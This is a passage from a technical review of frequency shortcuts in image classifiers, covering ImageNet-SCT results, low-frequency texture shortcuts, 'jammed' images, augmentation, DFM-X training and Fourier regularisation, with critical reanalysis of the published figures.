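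The training may also have targeted the wrong band. The later masking study found that the human channel is centred at 14 cycles per image, but the filter that defined the channel in training gave that frequency only about 0.2% of its maximum weight, so the phases there were almost completely scrambled. Repeating the experiment with a band centred at 14 cycles would better test whether the frequencies people use make a network robust.

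A smaller problem with the low-frequency test is that one of its three versions used the 1.5-pixel blur from Li and colleagues to determine which phases to keep. That blur halves the contrast at 4 cycles per image in a 32-pixel picture, but at 28 cycles in the 224-pixel pictures that Shao and colleagues used. The training could therefore leave much of an object's ordinary detail intact. The other two versions included much lower cutoffs, so this does not explain why the gains were small throughout.

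Shao and colleagues also point out that training images may be a poor way to imitate the visual system. In that system, the structure of the eye and brain helps determine which frequencies each cell responds to. A network with such limits built into its layers might behave differently, but an experimenter would have to show that the limits had not simply blocked the attack, as a fixed blur does.

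## When frequency shortcuts help or hurt on new images

A shortcut fails when its cue no longer appears with the category, but nearly all new photographs of zebras still show stripes. A network that relies on stripes will therefore classify these photographs well, so a high score on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test does not show that the network has learned anything else about zebras. To interpret the score, an experimenter has to know which of the new images still contain the cue.

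### A test set that keeps some cues and drops others

Wang and colleagues built such a test in 2023 for networks trained on ImageNet-10. Their ImageNet-SCT has ten categories, each a counterpart of one training category, with 70 images per category in styles such as cartoon, painting, sketch and toy. Three of the pairs matter most here:

- Fishing vessels replace container ships. The textures are similar, so a texture shortcut should still work.
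- Tabby cats replace Siamese cats. The shape is the same, so a shape shortcut should still work.
- Horses replace zebras. The shape is similar but the stripes are gone, so a stripe shortcut should fail.

The networks can only give the labels they learned, so "container ship" counts as correct for a fishing vessel and "zebra" for a horse. The table shows the share of correct answers on unfiltered images. The three middle rows show ResNet18s trained on images that the researchers altered in different ways.

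| Network | Fishing vessel | Tabby cat | Horse | Fire truck | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 43% | 27% | 3% | 61% | 37% |
| with AutoAugment | 40% | 40% | 0% | 61% | 42% |
| with AugMix | 41% | 27% | 3% | 56% | 40% |
| with stylised images | 64% | 49% | 0% | 69% | 49% |
| ResNet50 | 44% | 20% | 6% | 74% | 37% |
| VGG16 | 53% | 30% | 3% | 50% | 42% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the surviving cues raise accuracy on fishing vessels and tabby cats above the average, which gives a false impression of generalisation, while horses fail because the stripes are missing. Fishing vessels do score above average in five of the six networks. Tabby cats score below average in five, and their figure for the sixth looks like a misprint. The paper gives 49.14%, which is impossible with 70 images. Correcting it to 47.14% (33 out of 70) would make the ten categories average exactly the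 48.71% that the paper prints, and would put tabby cats below average in every network.

The horse scores are very low, but they measure how often horses are labelled "zebra", which is the wrong label. A network that has learned that zebras have stripes can reasonably label a horse as another four-legged animal, and one of the horses in the paper was labelled "ox". The scores also don't vary with the measured strength of the shortcut. ResNet18 recognised 80% of zebras from its top 5% of frequencies and VGG16 recognised only 6%, yet both labelled 3% of horses "zebra".

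The evidence that the ship cue still works on new images is also mixed. When Wang and colleagues filtered the new images with ResNet18's container ship mask, the network classified 21% of the fishing vessels as container ships, but also 34% of the other images. The frequencies kept by the mask did not distinguish fishing vessels from the other images, so the network probably used other information to recognise 43% of the fishing vessels in the unfiltered images. For the network trained with AugMix, the two rates on filtered images were 50% and 20%, which fits the shortcut explanation better.

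In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet18 with masks from their newer search, HFSS. The network recognised 89% of the tabby cats when the pictures were filtered with the Siamese cat mask, but only 27% when they were unfiltered. They take this as a sign that the shortcut is present in the new images. If so, other features of the unfiltered pictures usually outweighed it. The filter may also make most pictures look like the category, as with the window screens. In 2023, the network trained on stylised images labelled 93% of filtered tabby cats correctly, but it also gave that label to 74% of the other pictures.

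A test with CIFAR-10 networks is a more convincing example of a misleadingly high score. On ImageNet-10 pictures shrunk to 32 pixels, a ResNet50 recognised 96% of airliners, compared with an average of 64% over the ten categories. It still recognised 98% of airliners with only about 15% of the spectrum left. This suggests that a much simpler pattern was enough, perhaps a small object against plain sky, which both datasets would share. The 96% score alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned what an aeroplane looks like.

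### ImageNet categories with and without shortcuts

The 2025 paper also compares categories across all of ImageNet. For each of four networks, Wang and colleagues used a range of thresholds to split the categories into those the network could still recognise through the category's own 5% mask and those it could not. They then measured each group's average accuracy on several kinds of image.

| Test images | What differs from the training photographs | Shortcut categories compared with the rest |
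|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Nothing systematic | Better |
| ImageNet-v2 | Collected later by the same procedure | Better |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | Better |
| Adversarial images | Changes of up to 4/255 per pixel | Better, especially with strong shortcuts |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | About the same |
| ImageNet-R (200 categories) | Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions | Worse |

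Wang and colleagues plotted these averages but did not give the numbers in a table, so the directions are clearer than the sizes. Their explanation is that most of the shortcuts are textures, which largely survive in corrupted photographs but not in drawings. In their example, a network correctly identified a dugong, a large sea mammal, in corrupted and adversarial versions of a photograph, but failed on renditions of the animal.

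The first four rows are weak evidence that shortcuts help. The shortcut categories were already easier on ordinary photographs, and the network should still recognise a category with a very distinctive look after severe filtering or some added noise, whatever features it uses. An attack can also lower the network's confidence further on easy categories without changing its answer.

The last row is more informative because the order reverses, and it did so in all three runs of the search. But the groups are small: at a threshold of 0.5, ResNet18 had 22 shortcut categories out of 1,000, so if they are spread evenly, only four or five are among the 200 in ImageNet-R. A few categories that artists tend to draw in unusual ways could then produce the difference. The result also depends on the mask. When the mask kept 22% of the spectrum, the shortcut categories did slightly better than the others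 on renditions and sketches at low thresholds, although their accuracy still dropped more from its level on ordinary photographs.

CCT had far more shortcut categories than ResNet50 but was no less accurate overall. It scored 80.6% on ordinary photographs and 74.8% on ImageNet-v2, compared with 80.1% and 74.2% for ResNet50. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut can help if it does not stop the network from learning other features. However, CCT's tolerance of degraded images may have inflated its count of shortcut categories.

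### Shortcuts in the low frequencies

A drawing can leave out an object's texture without changing its category, but in some tasks texture defines the category. Şirin and colleagues studied several such tasks, including classifying fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope images of tissue, and found that the misleading cue was in the images' coarse structure.

They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and ordered its components from coarse to fine. They removed the coarsest components from both the training and the test images, one more at each step, and trained a new network from scratch each time. Each network was therefore tested on images filtered the same way as its training images, unlike in tests that filter only the test images.

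Removing coarse components raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. For a ResNet-50 on 40 kinds of ground surface, accuracy averaged over six training settings went as follows:

| Coarse components removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% |
| 4 (the best result) | 76.8% |
| 8 | 75.9% |

Almost all of the gain came from the first component, the average value of each colour channel. The network had apparently been using the picture's overall colour and brightness, which presumably depend on the light and the camera as well as on the surface. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the best gain was only 0.6 points.

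Shortcuts usually work on ordinary test images and fail elsewhere, but here the network did worse even on images from the same collection. Şirin and colleagues explain this with the theory of simplicity bias: a few coarse components are easy to learn from, and once they reduce the training loss, the network learns too little from the many fine components that would have worked better.

The low-frequency shortcut also made networks fragile. Mild artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%. Filtering out low frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%, but the gain would be smaller if only the network had changed, because the filter also removes much of the fog from the image before the network receives it.

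A test on real photographs avoids this difficulty because nobody has added a disturbance for the filter to remove. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 object categories in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on four settings and tested them on one of the other two. Removing coarse components raised accuracy by 8% for one of these two settings and 4% for the other, which suggests that the networks had been relying on coarse features of the background.

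Unlike fog, blur hardly affected the original networks, because they made little use of fine detail. Removing coarse components raised accuracy on blurred images in some cases and lowered it in others, because the networks then used better evidence but also depended on the frequencies that blur weakens. The remedy therefore trades vulnerability to fog for vulnerability to blur, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which is more common where the classifier will operate.

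Removing coarse components did not always help with ordinary images either. Two vision transformers got worse at classifying fabrics, perhaps because those pictures show people wearing the clothes, which adds a lot of irrelevant coarse structure. On galaxies and satellite photographs, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1%, so the coarse components held some real information about the category, but average accuracy on corrupted images rose by 3% to 7%.

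Large pretrained models had the problem to different degrees. With a new final layer trained to classify ground surfaces, DinoV2 gained up to 1.5% when low frequencies were removed, DinoV3 stayed level at first, and CLIP declined sharply. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies heavily on low frequencies, but its frozen layers could not adapt to the filtered images, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the decline. On tissue images, a ResNet-50 trained without low frequencies reached 88%, close to the 90% of Hibou-L, a specialist model more than ten times its size.

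### Fine detail that misleads

Fine detail can also mislead a classifier. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered photographs in which fine detail pushes an ordinary network towards the wrong answer. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, which is less sensitive to high frequencies, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network was more accurate overall (76.2% against 70.4%), but on 2,140 images (4.3%) only the adversarially trained network was right. They call these images "jammed".

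When everything above 50 cycles per image was removed, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, or about 680. But the filter would be a poor general remedy, because it also caused about 4,900 new errors among the 33,071 images that both networks had originally classified correctly, lowering the ordinary network's accuracy on them to 85.1%.

The recovery is also less surprising than it looks because Zhang and colleagues selected the jammed images for the ordinary network's errors, so any change to the pictures could only raise its score. Many of the images may be borderline cases where any small change would alter the network's answer. Trimming 2% from the edges and enlarging the picture again removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones, even though trimming does not target high frequencies. Zhang and colleagues argue that the misleading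 detail works only when it is exactly aligned with the rest of the picture, and that breaking one alignment creates others, but ordinary borderline errors would produce a similar turnover.

A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would help to decide between these accounts. It would also be right on some images that the first network gets wrong. If blurring those images corrected the first network's errors just as often, there would be little reason to attribute the errors to fine detail in particular.

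In the most useful experiment on frequency shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues combined the frequencies above 50 cycles from a jammed image with the lower frequencies of an image that both networks classified correctly. The hybrid received the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 labels at random. This transplant preserves the strength of every fine grating, so a rule based only on the amount of fine detail should have produced the wrong label more often. However, the coarse structure of the correctly classified images, which were easy to recognise, may have overridden the fine detail. Many jammed images probably mislead the network through edges and other structures that span both frequency ranges, which the transplant breaks apart.

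### Frequency preferences across 48 networks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether networks that rely on certain frequencies generalise worse. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Earlier comparisons had often mixed different network designs, so a correlation could come from the design.

For each network, they measured the shape share, the properties of its noise channel, and how much of its normal accuracy it kept on low-pass and high-pass images. They compared these measurements with its accuracy on four groups of test images: ordinary photographs, corrupted or naturally difficult photographs, renditions and sketches, and adversarial images.

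None of the measures predicted performance in all four groups. Networks with a larger shape share tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks that tolerated low-pass images better tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks, but across all 48 networks this tolerance had no meaningful correlation with performance in the other groups. The centre of the noise channel did not correlate with performance in any group, and the channel's width showed opposite trends for adversarial attacks and ordinary photographs.

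Networks that could use high frequencies tended to do better on everything except adversarial images, but beyond a certain point the benefit levelled off or reversed. Even the network best at using high frequencies recognised only 9% of images from them on average. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that frequency shortcuts shared by the training and test images could explain the benefit, though they doubt that so many different test sets would all contain the same shortcuts.

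The positive correlation also holds for renditions, where Wang and colleagues found that shortcut categories did worse. Both findings can be true because the correlation is across networks, while Wang and colleagues compared categories within a network. A network that can use more fine detail may do better on paintings in general and still fail on the few categories it recognises by texture alone. An average over 1,000 categories would hide those failures. The correlations are therefore evidence against a general rule such as "low frequencies are safer", but they cannot show that a particular shortcut is harmless.

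### Augmentation and larger networks

The usual defence against shortcuts is augmentation, which means altering the training images while keeping their labels. AutoAugment applies combinations of changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, chosen by an algorithm. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet18 with AutoAugment, one with AugMix and one on stylised images, then searched for shortcuts again. Each table cell gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate when only the category's top 5% of frequencies remain.

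| Training | Container ship | Siamese cat | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.12 |
| AutoAugment | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.26 / 0.01 |
| AugMix | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.01 |
| Stylised images | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.00 |

AugMix nearly eliminated the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Training on stylised images removed both but introduced the shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats. AutoAugment reduced all three, and no obvious new shortcut replaced them.

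AutoAugment's result may look better than it is, because this search deletes one frequency at a time. If a network has learned to handle altered images, its output may barely change after any single deletion, and the search would then choose its top 5% of frequencies almost at random. HFSS has found shortcuts that the older search missed, so running it on the AutoAugment network would show whether the shortcuts are gone or only harder to find.

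Larger networks do not reliably avoid shortcuts either. ResNet50's zebra shortcut was much weaker than ResNet18's, with a true positive rate of 0.16, but ResNet50 had a new shortcut for airliners, with a true positive rate of 0.54 and a false positive rate of 0.22. In HFSS tests on CIFAR-10, six categories had a true positive rate of at least 0.6 in ResNet18, compared with three in ResNet34 and two in ResNet50. However, the rate for airplanes rose from 0.71 in ResNet18 to more than 0.99 in ResNet50, where the shortcut alone was almost enough to identify them.

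The network trained on stylised images had the most extreme shortcut in the table and also the best average on ImageNet-SCT, 49% compared with 37% for ordinary training. Its training images resembled the artistic test images, and this resemblance probably mattered more than the shortcut. A better average on out-of-distribution images is therefore not evidence that an augmentation has removed shortcuts.

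### Training against the dominant frequencies

Wang, Brune and colleagues, in *DFM-X*, used the dominant frequency maps (DFMs) themselves to alter the training images. The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and compute a DFM for each category.
2. Start training a new network, and in each pass through the data select a fixed share of the images, such as 50%.
3. For each selected image, pick the DFM of a random category.
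4. If that category differs from the image's own, keep only the frequencies in the DFM. Otherwise leave the image unchanged.
5. Train on the result with the image's original label.

A truck might therefore appear with only the frequencies that the first network used for birds. Those frequencies no longer indicate a bird, so the new network has to learn something else.

The method made networks more robust while barely reducing ordinary accuracy. The table gives results for ResNet18 with half of the images selected. PGD is an attack that changes an image in many small steps, here by up to 4/255 per pixel in total.

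| Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 77.5% | 38.4% |
| DFM-X | 92.1% | 81.4% | 45.9% |
| AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% | 43.4% |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 92.0% | 84.6% | 51.0% |

(Under FGSM, the one-step attack in the 2025 ImageNet comparison, the ordinary network kept 54.3% at the same strength. The advantage of shortcut categories in that comparison might not survive a stronger attack.)

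Adding DFM-X to AugMix reduced errors on noisy images by about 18% but increased errors on blurred, weather-affected and digitally altered ones by 4% to 6%, a trade-off the averages don't show. The combination worked better on ResNet34, where it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 83.7% to 86.4% with 30% of the images selected.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to a wider use of frequencies, but they did not search the new networks for shortcuts. They also did not compare their masks with random ones that keep the same number of frequencies. If random masks worked equally well, the benefit would come from training on filtered images, and locating the shortcuts would add nothing.

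The fourth step also creates a new cue. No bird image is filtered through the bird mask during training, so a training image with that spectrum is certainly not a bird. With ten categories this is only a small clue, but training still rewards the network for using it. This would make the true positive rate on birds filtered through the old mask, the most obvious check, misleading. The rate would be low if the network had learned never to classify such images as birds, even if it still relied on the same frequencies in whole images. A fair check would need a new search on the new network, as well as whole images in which only the cue or only the category is present.

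### Fourier regularisation

Training can also change a network's sensitivity to different frequencies directly, without changing the images. Krishnamachari and colleagues did this with Fourier regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that steers the input gradient towards a chosen range of frequencies. They used it to train the low-frequency networks that tolerated blur so well but lost some accuracy on unfiltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

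This method changes which frequencies a network responds to, whether or not those frequencies were misleading. Pushing a network towards low frequencies might make it depend less on a zebra's stripes, but on ground surfaces it could strengthen the reliance on overall colour and brightness that Şirin and colleagues had to remove. Pushing it towards high frequencies could do the reverse. The engineer has to know which cue is misleading before choosing a range, and one range for the whole network may be wrong for some categories. Photographs of people in zebra-patterned clothes, and of zebras so near or far that their stripes have an unusual frequency, would test the result for the zebra category.
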